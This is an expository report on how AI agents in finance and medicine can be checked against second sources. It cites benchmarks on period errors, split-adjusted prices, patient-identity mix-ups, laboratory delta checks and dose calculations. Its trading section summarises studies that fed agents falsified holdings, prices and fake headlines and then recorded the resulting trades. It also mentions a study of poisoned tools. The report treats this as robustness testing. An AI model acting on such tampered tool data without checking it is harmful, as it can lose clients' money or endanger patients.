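Rounding matters for very cheap shares. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that look up current market data, describes a Hong Kong share whose opening price fell from 0.039 to 0.038 Hong Kong dollars. Both prices round to 0.04 at two decimals. An investor who uses 0.04 when the price is 0.038 overstates the value of the holding by about 5%.

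Share counts and cash in the investor's and custodian's records should match exactly once the agent has allowed for timing. The investor's record may include today's trades, while the custodian lists only settled ones, in which the shares and money have changed hands. If the custodian shows 10,000 shares and the investor bought 500 this morning, the investor's record should show 10,500. An agent that instead accepted any difference up to 5% would accept 10,500 even if the 500 shares didn't exist.

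Identifiers and account numbers often have check digits, which catch most typing errors. The last digit of an ISIN, the international code for a security, is calculated from the others with a fixed formula. But Apple's code (US0378331005) and Microsoft's (US5949181045) both satisfy the formula, so a valid code can still belong to the wrong company. The agent's software also has to compare the company's name, share class, exchange and currency with the request.

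A fraudster's bank account likewise has a valid number. If an invoice arrives with new bank details, somebody should call the supplier on a phone number from earlier records, not the one on the invoice. Banks in some countries, including the UK, also compare the payee's name with the name on the account before sending a transfer.

### A stale share count after a split

Suppose a customer owns 1,000 shares at $1,000 each, worth $1,000,000 in total. The company then splits each share into ten (a 10-for-1 split), so the customer has 10,000 shares at $100 each, still worth $1,000,000. If the price service has the new price but the agent's record still shows 1,000 shares, the agent reports that the holding is worth $100,000.

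| Check | Does it catch the error? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Format | No | Both values are positive numbers in the right fields |
| Plausible price | No | $100 is an ordinary share price, and it is correct |
| Second price source | No | It also returns $100 |
| Custodian's record | Yes | It shows 10,000 shares |
| Corporate-action notice | Yes | It gives the ratio and the date, so the software can expect ten times as many shares |
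| Continuity of value | Yes, with the right return | $900,000 has vanished without a sale or a fall in the market |

A second price source would not have caught the error, because the price was correct and the mistake was in the other half of the calculation. A developer who buys another price feed after such an incident would be paying only to confirm the price.

The checks that do work have conditions. If the custodian hasn't booked the new shares yet, both records show 1,000 and agree with each other, so only the notice exposes the problem. A continuity check compares today's value with what the software expects:

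expected value = yesterday's value × (1 + *r*) + purchases − sales,

where *r* is the share's return since yesterday. If *r* allows for the split, it is close to zero, and the software expects about $1,000,000. If the software calculates *r* from the raw prices, it gets −90% and expects $100,000, which is what the faulty record shows.

Continuity checks also miss small events. If a company gives its shareholders 3% more shares, the price falls by about 2.9%, which looks like an ordinary daily drop. The agent then understates the holding by 2.9%. Comparing its share count with the custodian's record shows the missing shares.

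The mistake becomes expensive when the agent acts on it. If its instructions are to keep $1,000,000 in this company, it will buy another 9,000 shares for $900,000, leaving the customer with $1,900,000 in one company. The error can also overstate the holding's value. If the share count updates before the price does, 10,000 shares at $1,000 appear to be worth $10,000,000.

The same mismatch distorts ratios. A company that earned $50 a share before the split traded at 20 times earnings. With the new price and the old earnings per share, the ratio appears to be 2, and the agent may recommend the share as a bargain.

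### Why an old balance sheet passes

Company accounts must satisfy certain equations, called accounting identities, which software can check without a second source. The best known is that assets equal liabilities plus equity, where equity is what would be left for the owners after the company paid its debts. Suppose a company reported assets of $450 million, liabilities of $280 million and equity of $170 million last year, and $500 million, $310 million and $190 million this year. If an agent combines this year's assets with last year's liabilities and equity, the check fails because $500 million does not equal $450 million.

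But last year's balance sheet passes this check, because 280 + 170 still equals 450. The identity only shows that the figures are consistent with each other, so it can't detect a balance sheet from the wrong year or the wrong company. The two sides also still match if the agent reads thousands as millions, because every figure is then 1,000 times too large.

Other identities have the same weakness. Cash at the start of a year plus that year's net cash flow should equal cash at the end, apart from exchange-rate effects, but a complete set of old accounts also passes this check. Companies sometimes restate earlier figures, and both the original and corrected versions can balance.

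The agent has to compare a balance sheet's period end and filing date with the company's list of filings to find out whether it is the latest. For companies listed in the United States, that list is in EDGAR, the public database of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *Finance Agent Benchmark*, Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu (2025) used EDGAR filings to verify the answers to 537 questions written by financial experts. Some of the questions ask for adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit that companies define for themselves. Two sources can therefore give different values without either being wrong, so the agent needs the company's definition before it treats the difference as an error.

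### Correct data for the wrong period

Agents often retrieve a correct number that answers a different question. Kim and Huang (2026), in *FinRetrieval*, asked agents 500 questions that each had one number as the answer, such as a company's revenue in a given quarter. In eight of the set-ups, the agents could query a database from Daloopa, a financial data company. The researchers examined 524 wrong answers from these set-ups. Only one came from a system failure such as a timeout and 22 from mislabelled data. The agents themselves caused the other 501:

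| Agent's error | Share of the 501 |
|---|---|
| Wrong period | 43% |
| Wrong series, such as gross production in place of net | 17% |
| Wrong field, such as the year to date in place of the quarter | 10% |
| Wrong sign | 7% |
| Poor search strategy | 4% |
| Other | 20% |

Many period errors arose because a company's financial year can differ from the calendar year. Daloopa labels the year from April 2022 to March 2023 as 2022, but agents tended to look for it under 2023 and retrieved the following year's figures. Agents made a similar mistake with quarters at Smith & Wesson, whose financial year ends in April. Its fourth quarter of 2015 ended in April 2015, but agents asked for October to December.

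Agents also confused the period in which a company makes a forecast with the period the forecast covers. In March 2021, the software company Domo forecast revenue of at least $56.5 million for the following quarter. The database files forecasts under the period in which the company made them, but agents searched under the quarter the forecast covered and found $60 million, from a later announcement.

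The best-performing agent was about 96% accurate for companies whose fiscal year ends in December, both in the United States and elsewhere. Its accuracy was 64.7% for non-US companies whose fiscal year ends in March, though that figure is based on only 17 questions.

A second database won't catch these errors if the agent sends it the same wrong request. If both databases label years as Daloopa does, both will return revenue for the wrong year. The comparison therefore has to include the period's start and end dates. Kim and Huang suggest explaining the labels in the tool's description, which could address nearly two thirds of the best agent's errors, but they didn't test this.

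Both researchers work for Daloopa, and the correct answers came from its database, so the test is a poor measure of how often the database is wrong. They also left out about 9% of the database: values that software had tagged without human review, which they say have higher error rates, and values that someone had calculated. An agent that uses the whole database may get more wrong data than the 22 cases suggest.

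### Web search as a source

Web search appears to be a poor second source for exact figures, though it is the easiest to add. In Kim and Huang's test, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 90.8% of questions correctly with the database and 19.8% with web search alone. That gap exaggerates the difference between the sources, because Claude's search tool returned only short extracts and the agent gave up on 55% of the questions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose search tools could open whole pages, scored 70.8% and 69.2% with web search, compared with about 90% with the database.

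Newer models do only a little better, although on different questions. In Wang and colleagues' test, six current models with general web search correctly answered between 70.9% (Kimi K3) and 76.7% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of the questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 74.5%. The questions are in Chinese and ask for values such as a share's latest closing price. For each question, a small program fetches the current answer from a professional data service every day. Over three days in September 2026, 76 of 109 answers changed, and an answer copied one day was wrong the next for about 60% of the questions.

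The agents' errors often came from pages that used a different definition from the one in the question, and rarely from too little searching. Agents typically made several searches and compared two or three pages before answering. Websites adjust historical prices for splits and dividends in different ways, so a share can have several published prices for the same day. For a share that seldom trades, agents reported a day with no trades as the latest session. They calculated the value of a day's trading in a US share by multiplying the share volume by the closing price, although most of those shares had traded at other prices.

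Some of these differences are too small to matter for most purposes. Agents that relied on a data aggregator gave the yield on a two-year Chinese government bond as 1.247%, while the official figure was 1.2439%. On $1,000,000, the gap is $31 a year. An agent that stopped for every difference this small would seldom finish its work, but it still needs to check how each source defines a price, because adjusting for a stock split can change the price tenfold.

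The researchers didn't give the same agents access to the professional service, so the test doesn't show how much a better source would have helped. They also treated the service's data as correct, so any error in it becomes an error in the scoring.

### Claims and the data behind them

*AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) examined longer answers. It gave 230 questions from real users to 18 combinations of model and agent software, then broke each answer into single claims. A claim was grounded if something the agent had retrieved or calculated supported it. It was a hallucination if nothing the agent had retrieved supported it and outside evidence contradicted it.

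The share of grounded claims was 26.3 percentage points higher in answers where the agent had used financial data, after the researchers adjusted for differences between agents and question types. Among answers where the agent had retrieved some evidence, the difference was 8.3 points, so much of the larger figure probably reflects the difference between looking something up and answering from memory. The researchers don't claim that financial data caused the improvement, because agents chose when to fetch it and may have done so for questions whose answers were easier to support.

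Between 0.9% and 47.0% of answers contained at least one hallucinated claim, depending on the combination. These rates exclude the errors that most need a second source. If a tool returns a wrong price and the agent repeats it, the claim counts as grounded, though the researchers can still lower the answer's quality score for it.

Agents also sometimes made mistakes with the right data. One wrote that shares of the toy maker Pop Mart had risen 16.6% since the start of the year. It had retrieved an August report that the shares were down 18% for the year at HK$153.70, and a September price of HK$155.10. The shares had therefore started the year at about HK$187 and fallen by about 17%. Repeating the calculation would have caught the wrong sign without a second source.

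### Trading on false data

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of what false holdings data can do. It simulated trading by replaying one month of US share prices, with no trading fees. Each agent started with $5,000 and could trade about 100 large technology and other shares. Adaptive agents chose their own tools, while procedural agents followed fixed steps.

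In one test, the researchers altered the share counts the agents saw when they looked up their holdings, but kept a correct log elsewhere. The procedural agent always saw that it owned a certain stock, so it kept selling. Because the simulation allowed short selling (selling borrowed shares, which the seller must later buy back), the agent built up a large bet against a rising market and lost 61% of its money. Comparing the reported holdings with the correct log would have revealed the problem after the first sale.

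The false data always showed that the adaptive agent owned none of one share, so it kept buying. The share happened to rise, and the agent made 9.8% in the month, compared with 7.8% with correct data. A developer who judged the agent by its profit would have concluded that the false data had done no harm, although the agent's risk was much more concentrated than its data showed.

False prices also changed what the agents did. On one simulated day, the price tool showed Microsoft at $200 and Apple at $100, about 60% below their real prices. The agent took this for a bargain and spent 78% of its cash. A second price source would have shown that these prices were false. A rule that checked only for large falls would have flagged them but couldn't have distinguished a false price from a crash or a split. Confirming a split again requires the company's notice.

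Yan and colleagues' figures for fake news are harder to interpret. The adaptive agent's return fell from 11.6% with real news to 5.3% when fake news was added. The procedural agent made 5.8% with fake news, more than the 0.9% it made with clean data in another part of the study. One month of returns seems too noisy to measure the damage, and the paper gives no margins of error.

People have also traded on false news. In 2000, a fake press release about the technology company Emulex cut its market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) showed a version of the release to three current models that each managed a simulated holding of 300 shares. All three models sold all their shares every time.

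An invented headline about an SEC investigation led DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash to sell in every case, and GPT-5.6 Luna to sell in 77% of cases. But Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions involving two other hoaxes, a false tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013 and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon. It usually wrote that the news needed confirmation.

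Gemini's caution was less reliable. When the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original 2013 hoax did, Gemini often recognised the hoax and sold in 28% of decisions. When the researchers replaced his name with "the President", it sold in 96%. An agent that recognises a famous hoax may therefore still act on a new one.

The same study reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents. None described both a record of where its news came from and a check against another source. Seven had released code, and none of those seven used code outside the model to limit losses or holdings. None of the released code could place a real order, so these are research prototypes, and a company would have to add the missing safeguards before connecting one to a broker. The review doesn't cover the private systems of banks and funds.

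Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market to estimate the effect of such checks. On its own, the fake headline lowered the price by 0.1%. With 400 agents that behaved like the three models, the price fell by about 9.6%. Requiring a second source before an agent could act on a headline reduced the fall to 0.1%, but the simulation guaranteed this result because no second source carried the story. When the check failed for half of the agents, as it might if another outlet copied the headline, the price still fell by at least 5% in 88% of runs.

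When sources disagree, an agent should stop and ask rather than sell as a precaution. Rules that stopped an agent from trading after a large loss limited the fall in price. Stop-loss orders, which sell automatically after such a loss, made the fall much worse because each sale pushed the price down and triggered more sales. In 400 of 450 simulated shocks, the price fell by more than half.

Rules that stop orders can also take effect when there is no shock. One rule froze orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. In an hour without any shock, it stopped the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents 2.4 times. A looser limit reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

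### Checks that finance already requires

Financial firms compared their data with independent sources long before they had AI agents, and the rules often require it. The most basic comparison is reconciliation, in which a firm compares its own record of trades, holdings and cash with the records of its banks, custodians and trading partners, and explains every difference. This would catch the stale share count after a split.

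Independent price verification checks the values that traders give their own holdings. The international Basel standards for banks call for staff outside the trading desk to verify market prices, or the inputs to pricing models, at least once a month. Outside staff do this because traders may benefit from a flattering price, but the check also catches honest errors. It wouldn't catch the split, because the $100 price is correct.

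Pre-trade controls block an order before it reaches the market. The US SEC's market access rule requires brokers to reject orders that exceed suitable limits on price or size, or that look like duplicates. European rules for automated trading require similar limits. An order for 9,000 shares at $100 could pass all these checks, since the price is right and the size may be normal for the account. A limit on the total holding would catch it if the broker's software used its own count of 10,000 shares, but not if it used the agent's count of 1,000.

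A firm that reconciles its holdings every night will find the missing 9,000 shares the next morning, but an agent can place many orders before then. The firm therefore has to compare the holding with the custodian's record before each order that depends on it, as well as at the end of the day.

Public warnings about trading agents have mostly concerned the market as a whole. Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about agents that make similar trades at the same time. Wang and Saxena also cite a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software, in which 72% of US banks lacked a way to shut down an AI model or a procedure for reporting its failures.

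## Which medical data need a second source

An agent needs a second source for any entry in a medical record that could lead to harmful treatment if it were wrong. A custodian's ledger can usually settle how many shares somebody owns, but many medical entries have no equally authoritative source. For example, pharmacy records can show that a patient collected a drug, but not that the patient takes it. Sometimes the second source has to be the patient or a clinician.

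| Data | How the record goes wrong | What can confirm it | What only a person can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Another patient's record, or two records for one patient | Date of birth and record number, a wristband barcode | Who is in the bed |
| Current medications | A stopped drug still listed, a new one missing | Pharmacy records, the last discharge letter | What the patient takes at home |
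| Allergies | An empty list, or a side effect entered as an allergy | Old letters, other hospitals' records | What the reaction was |
| Weight | Pounds read as kilograms, an old or guessed value | Earlier weights, height | Today's weight, on a scale |
| Laboratory values | Wrong unit, old sample, preliminary result, another patient's blood | The laboratory's own system, earlier results | Whether a sudden change fits the illness |
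| Kidney function | An estimate from an old blood test or a wrong weight | A new calculation from the latest values | Whether the kidneys are changing too fast for the formula |
| Drug references | An old edition, or a dose for another form of the drug | The official product label | Whether the benefit justifies the risk |

### The right patient

The patient's identity has to be checked before anything else, because even an accurate allergy list is dangerous if it belongs to someone else. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a newborn who was prescribed psychiatric drugs meant for the mother, and a man who lost a healthy kidney because he had the same name as another patient. In a third case, staff let a patient in cardiac arrest die because they had opened someone else's record, which contained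 an order not to resuscitate. Swiss doctors reported similar mistakes in *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*. One had searched for a patient and clicked on the name, but the previous patient's record was still open.

A patient can also have two records. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* reports that about 5% to 10% of hospital records are duplicates and attributes up to 92% of them to mistakes at registration. An agent that queries only one of the two records gets a partial response. Every entry is about the right patient, but a penicillin allergy may be listed only in the other record.

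The standard safeguard is to check two identifiers. Before giving a drug or taking blood, a nurse asks for the patient's name and date of birth and checks both against the wristband and the order. A room number doesn't count, because patients move. Many hospitals also scan a barcode on the wristband. Weatherford and colleagues cite an analysis in which tubes containing the wrong patient's blood were less than a third as common at hospitals with electronic identification as at those with manual checks.

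*Reduction in Hospital-Wide Clinical Laboratory Specimen Identification Errors following Process Interventions* followed one hospital from 2005 to 2014. The hospital tightened its rules for accepting specimens, then added electronic identification and barcode labels. The rate of identification errors fell from 0.0511% to 0.0015%, and the yearly count fell from 1,023 to 58. Other changes over the decade may have helped, and the figures include only detected errors.

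Barcodes confirm a patient's identity only if staff scan the wristband the patient is wearing. Some staff scan a copy away from the bed, and the software accepts it even though nobody has checked the patient. Limiting doctors to one open patient record at a time didn't reduce wrong-patient errors in a randomised trial and several other studies, so Weatherford and colleagues removed that recommendation from US guidance.

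### Agents that write to the wrong record

Agents seem to pay little attention to patient identity. *Clinical Agents Don’t Care* describes a test in which six models copied diagnosis codes from emergency visits into patient records. Each received ten visits by one patient and could write "UNKNOWN" if unsure. The researchers altered one visit by replacing its whole header with another patient's, changing one digit of the record number, or shifting the patient's age.

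Across 1.2 million tool calls, the agents mostly copied the codes anyway. GPT-4.1 wrote "UNKNOWN" in 17.4% of runs with a swapped header and never detected the smaller changes. GPT-4.1 nano detected 4.4% of the swapped headers and under 1% of the rest. GPT-5-chat never identified a mismatch, though it left out an answer in 12.6% of cases.

These models are no longer the newest, and they were asked to copy codes. Apart from the "UNKNOWN" option, the task didn't mention checking identity. A shifted age is also weaker evidence of a mix-up than a different name, because patients get older between visits. Missing the swapped header is harder to excuse, since it named a different person.

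Handling ten visits at once may have contributed. Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) found in *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* that a single agent's accuracy on retrieval, extraction and dosing tasks fell from 73.1% with five tasks to 16.6% with 80. When an orchestrator gave each task to a separate agent, accuracy fell only from 90.6% to 65.3%. They didn't test identity errors, but separate runs for separate patients would at least keep one patient's data out of another's context.

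Ordinary software can do the comparison better than a model. The review *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology* recommends fixed checks on patient identifiers before treatment decisions. The program around the agent would compare the record number, name and date of birth in every response with those of the patient in the request, and block the write if any differed. A check digit in the record number would also catch the one-digit change, but not the swapped header. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) include such patient mismatches among the faults they inject in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*.

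### Medication lists and allergies

Medication lists go wrong mainly because several people prescribe and nobody is responsible for the whole list. Doctors also often start a note by copying the last one. If a doctor stops a drug in March but leaves it on the list, it can reappear in the notes for April, May and June. An agent that finds it in all three may take the repetition as confirmation that the patient still takes the drug.

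The established check is medication reconciliation, which hospitals carry out when a patient arrives, moves between wards or goes home:

1. A nurse or pharmacist builds a list from at least two sources, usually the patient or a carer and the pharmacy's or family doctor's records.
2. They compare it with what the hospital has prescribed.
3. A prescriber decides whether each difference is deliberate.
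4. The team records the reasons and passes the new list to whoever treats the patient next.

An agent can do much of the first two steps. The third needs someone who knows the treatment plan, since a blood thinner could be missing by mistake or because a surgeon stopped it before an operation. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US patient-safety organisation, made preventing medication errors at these transitions one of its new best practices for 2024–2025, according to its *Survey shows room for improvement with three new best practices for hospitals*. The evidence that reconciliation finds discrepancies is stronger than the evidence that it prevents harm.

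An agent that searches only the coded parts of a record can easily miss past reactions to drugs. *A descriptive exploratory study of how admissions caused by medication-related harm are documented* covers 64 hospital patients with a confirmed diagnosis of such harm somewhere in their records. Only six had a matching diagnosis code. Of the other 58, the discharge letter stated the harm explicitly for 33, only implied it for 21 and did not mention it for four. An agent that searched the codes would have found 9% of the 64 patients, and one that also found every explicit statement would have found 61%.

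An allergy record should include the reaction and its date as well as the name of the drug. "Penicillin" alone may refer to a life-threatening reaction last year or an upset stomach in childhood, and many people with a recorded penicillin allergy tolerate the drug when a specialist tests them. Wrongly deleting an allergy is usually more dangerous than wrongly keeping one, so an agent should treat a newly reported allergy from any source as real until someone has checked it, but let a clinician decide whether to remove an old one.

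A drug interaction checker can only check the drugs on the list it receives. Taking warfarin, a blood thinner, with ibuprofen bought at a supermarket can cause serious bleeding. If the ibuprofen isn't in the patient's record, the checker correctly reports no interaction among the listed drugs. A second interaction database would return the same result from the same list, and only the patient can report the missing drug.

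Software can also compare drugs with diagnoses and raise an alert when they don't match. An order for insulin in a record with no mention of diabetes may mean that the doctor opened the wrong record, or that the list of diagnoses is incomplete. In a report on such alerts, Lambert (2022) describes incomplete lists as common across health systems. The alert should therefore prompt a question without blocking the order.

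References for doses and interactions also need to be checked. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* points out that developers rely on outside guidelines to keep medical agents accurate, so the safeguard fails if the agent picks an unreliable one. Two good references can give different doses because they cover different forms of the drug, such as tablets and injections, or different age groups. The agent has to check that both references cover the same form, route, condition and age group before it treats the difference as an error.

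### A weight in pounds

Suppose a patient weighs 154 pounds (70 kg), and a nurse types 154 into a field for kilograms. For a drug dosed at 5 mg per kilogram, the agent calculates 770 mg, which is 2.2 times the correct dose of 350 mg.

| Check | Does it catch the error? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Format | No | 154 is a positive number in the right field |
| Unit field | No | It says "kg", because the nurse's mistake made the unit wrong |
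| Plausible range | No | Some adults do weigh 154 kg |
| Earlier weights | Yes, if someone measured them separately | A rise from 70 to 154 is 120%, and a ratio of 2.2 suggests pounds |
| Height | Perhaps | At 170 cm, the body mass index is 53 where it should be 24, which is rare but possible |
| Maximum single dose | Depends on the limit | A limit of 500 mg stops the order, but a limit of 1,000 mg doesn't |
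| Maximum dose per kilogram | No | 770 mg is exactly 5 mg per kilogram of the wrong weight |
| Weighing the patient again | Yes | The scale doesn't depend on the record |

The unit field does help when the mistake happens after the weight is recorded. If the record correctly says "154 lb" and a tool drops the unit before passing the weight to the agent, a rule that rejects any weight without a unit will stop the calculation.

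A maximum dose protects children less well than adults. At 5 mg per kg, a child who weighs 44 pounds (20 kg) should get 100 mg. If the 44 is misread as kilograms, the calculated dose is 220 mg, which is too high for the child but still well below the adult limit of 500 mg. A hospital therefore needs separate limits by age.

The comparison with earlier weights fails if they all came from the same entry. The nurse's 154 may pass automatically into the anaesthetist's form, the pharmacy system and the discharge letter. An agent that looks in all four places finds the same weight in each, even though every copy came from a single typing mistake. The agent needs a weight from another day or another scale, with a record of who took it. Even then, the software can't always tell which value is wrong. If the 154 is last month's entry and today's weight is correctly entered as 70 kg, the patient appears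 to have lost more than half their weight.

The wrong weight can also disable the check on kidney function. The Cockcroft–Gault formula, which pharmacists often use to adjust doses, estimates how much blood a man's kidneys clear of creatinine, a waste product, in millilitres per minute:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL).

For an 80-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.5, the formula gives 39 with the correct weight and 86 with the wrong one. If the reference says to halve the dose below 50, the correct dose is 175 mg. Because the agent uses the result of 86, it doesn't halve the dose and proposes 770 mg, which is 4.4 times the correct dose.

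Another common formula, which doesn't use weight, gives about 47 for the same man, adjusted to a standard body size. The gap between 47 and 86 would be a good reason to weigh him again. But both formulas use the same creatinine result, so comparing them wouldn't reveal a mistake in the blood test.

### Unit, time and status of a laboratory result

A laboratory number means little without its unit. A blood glucose of 20 is dangerously high in millimoles per litre, the unit used in the UK, but dangerously low in milligrams per decilitre, the unit used in the US. Confusing the two could lead to giving insulin to a patient who needs sugar, or the reverse, and either mistake could be fatal.

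The agent also needs the time of the blood draw and the status of the result. A laboratory may report a preliminary result, then a final one, then a correction. A blood culture with no growth after one day can grow bacteria on the second day, which makes the first report out of date.

### Automatic release of results

Laboratories handle too many results for a specialist to read each one, so many let software release the unremarkable ones. Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues (2025), in *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics of the Croatian Society*, set out the standard rules:

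1. The patient's age and sex are on file, since normal values depend on them.
2. The analyser has reported no problem, such as a clot or too little blood.
3. The sample doesn't contain too much fat, bile pigment or material from burst red cells, all of which distort results.
4. The value lies within a range that the laboratory has set for automatic release.
5. The value isn't critical. A critical result goes to a specialist, who checks it and alerts the clinician at once.
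6. The change from the patient's previous result is within limits (the delta check).

Any result that breaks a rule is held until a specialist reviews it. Laboratories can add rules that compare related tests. For example, conjugated bilirubin is part of total bilirubin, so it can't be higher than the total. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* describes one hospital's system, which had 359 rules for 60 tests.

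Autoverification systems release most results without a specialist's review. They released 75.2% of 57,488 samples in *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* and 78.9% of 83,699 in *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays*, a study of clotting tests. In a trial of the thyroid system, two senior technologists reviewed 151 of the 4,540 results it had passed and found none it should have stopped. A sample of that size is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 2%, and a reviewer who sees only the numbers may not be able to tell that the blood came from the wrong patient.

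Small errors can also go unnoticed for a long time. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* reports that changes in voltage or water quality slightly altered some salt measurements. The results stayed within the delta limits, so the software kept approving them until people noticed the problem during a manual review. The laboratory then narrowed its limits.

### How well the delta check works

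The delta check dates from 1974, when *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* says Nosanchuk and Gottman proposed it as a way to find samples from the wrong patient. The software calculates

*D* = (current result − previous result) ÷ previous result × 100%

and stops the result if *D* is outside the limits. If a patient's creatinine rises from 80 to 130 micromoles per litre, *D* is +62.5%.

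Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, derived limits from a year of results at a Barcelona hospital and applied them to 43 real errors. In 12 of these, the sample carried the wrong patient's label. In the other 31, fluid from a drip had contaminated the blood. These are the results for the best combination of five tests:

| Test | Limits | Wrong label, caught | Drip fluid, caught |
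|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium | −19% to +22% | 6 of 12 | 21 of 30 |
| Albumin | −17% to +21% | 5 of 5 | 9 of 18 |
| Creatinine | −25% to +40% | 10 of 12 | 15 of 31 |
| Glucose | −37% to +68% | 3 of 12 | 21 of 31 |
| Haemoglobin | −18% to +20% | 6 of 12 | 17 of 30 |

Together, the five tests caught all 43 errors. That figure overstates how well the tests work, because the errors came from the laboratory's log of problems its staff had already found. The log would not include mix-ups between patients with similar blood.

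The limits behind the perfect score also cause many false alerts, because the researchers set each pair so that 10% of ordinary changes fall outside it. If the five tests were independent, 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of ordinary reports would trigger at least one alert. Related tests tend to move together, so the real share is probably lower, but still far too high for an agent that has to stop at every alert. Wider limits reduce the number of alerts. In *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing*, a study of a long-term blood sugar test, only 1.09% of results failed the delta check.

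The best tests for finding mix-ups vary little within one person and a lot between people. Rimac and colleagues measure this by dividing the variation within a person by the variation between people, so a lower score is better. Creatinine scores 0.27 and potassium 0.74, which means another person's creatinine is more likely to stand out. The Barcelona results agree, since creatinine caught 10 of the 12 mislabelled samples and potassium caught 6. But red blood cell size caught only 4, despite a score of 0.21. These rankings are uncertain because there were so few errors.

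People also ignore the alerts. Schifman, Talbert and Souers collected 6,541 of them from 49 laboratories for *Delta check practices and outcomes*. Schifman told CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, that a tenth of the laboratories left almost 80% or more of their alerts uninvestigated.

Grimm, AuBuchon and colleagues point out that comparing a patient's blood type with an earlier result won't catch a mix-up if the patient has no earlier type on file, or if the two patients involved have the same type. In a population that is 45% type O, 40% A, 11% B and 4% AB, two random people share a type 38% of the time, so the comparison would miss more than a third of mix-ups.

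Models that look at many tests at once do better, at least in simulations. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)* describes one that compared 11 test results from the same patient within 36 hours. *Clinlabomics* reports that this model separated artificial mix-ups from genuine pairs with a score of 0.97 (0.5 is chance) and considerably outperformed delta checks on single tests. On another task with only two blood sugar tests, a model scored 0.79 and laboratory experts scored at most 0.73, so having a specialist recheck the numbers isn't a reliable safeguard either.

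Real mix-ups are also much rarer than simulated ones. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* puts them at about 1 in 1,000 samples, which is probably an underestimate. At that rate, a detector that catches 90% of mix-ups and wrongly flags 5% of good samples would raise about 55 false alarms for each mix-up it found.

When a result fails a delta check, an agent should ask for a new sample and tell the clinician about the result without waiting for the new one. A sudden rise in potassium may be a labelling error, but it may also be real and could stop the patient's heart.

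### Early interpretations in intensive care

An agent can read every value correctly and still rely on an interpretation that the values no longer support. *RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the records of 94 intensive-care stays. At 930 points in these stays, an agent had to judge whether the patient was improving, stable or deteriorating, list the urgent problems and recommend up to five actions. It saw only the data up to that moment. Senior doctors who knew the whole stay had labelled the right answers and the "red flag" actions that could cause harm.

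The share of harmful recommendations, meaning those that matched a red flag, ranged from 8.0% to 47.3%, depending on the model and how it received the record. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate when it used ICU-Evo, a memory system the researchers built to keep recent readings, trends, major events, summaries and hypotheses about the patient. Compared with a simple search of the record, ICU-Evo raised the share of points at which GPT-5.4 made at least one suitable recommendation from 48.0% to 67.6%, but it also raised the share of harmful recommendations from 23.4% to 47.3%. The researchers found that agents tend to recognise part of a syndrome and propose the full treatment before ruling out reasons against it.

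The reviewing doctors judged with hindsight, so some of these recommendations may have looked reasonable at the time. With the same hindsight, they rated 5.2% of the hospital staff's 2,196 recorded actions as potentially harmful. An agent that confirms its plan by looking up what doctors did before can repeat their mistakes.

Shen and colleagues also report that agents commit to an early interpretation and ignore later evidence. Their main figure comes from Qwen3-235B, which made a suitable recommendation at 52.6% of points with all of ICU-Evo and at 60.1% without ICU-Evo's stored hypotheses. But removing the log of major events helped almost as much (59.5%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro made suitable recommendations less often without the hypotheses. The researchers ran each set-up only once. Premature commitment is a plausible explanation, but these figures don't separate it from other possible causes.

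Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.987 out of 1 for matching the doctors' view of the patient's condition when it could read the whole stay, but only 0.365 when it used ICU-Evo and had only the data so far. The researchers conclude that the model has the medical knowledge but is bad at combining evidence over time. Some of the gap must come from the later data, which show how the patient fared.

Other evidence suggests that medical agents commit to answers too readily. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 real patient cases, and every system gave a definite answer more often than the evidence allowed. Up to a fifth of the correct verdicts rested on an explicitly prohibited investigation.

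A developer can reduce the risk by storing an interpretation separately from the measurements, with its date and the values it was based on, so that the agent can check it against newer measurements. The agent's earlier summary can't serve as a second source, because it came from the same data.

### Duties to verify

Accreditation rules require US hospitals to check at least two patient identifiers before giving a drug or taking a sample, and to compare a patient's medications with new orders. US laboratory rules require life-threatening results to be reported immediately. If a laboratory later finds an error in a result, it must notify whoever ordered the test and issue a corrected report.

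Since 2022, US hospitals in a federal payment programme for electronic records have also had to assess themselves every year against the SAFER Guides, a set of recommendations for using such records safely. The guide on patient identification, which Weatherford and colleagues updated, recommends wristband barcodes, patient photographs and check digits. Hospitals only have to complete the assessment, so they can comply without adopting all of these measures.

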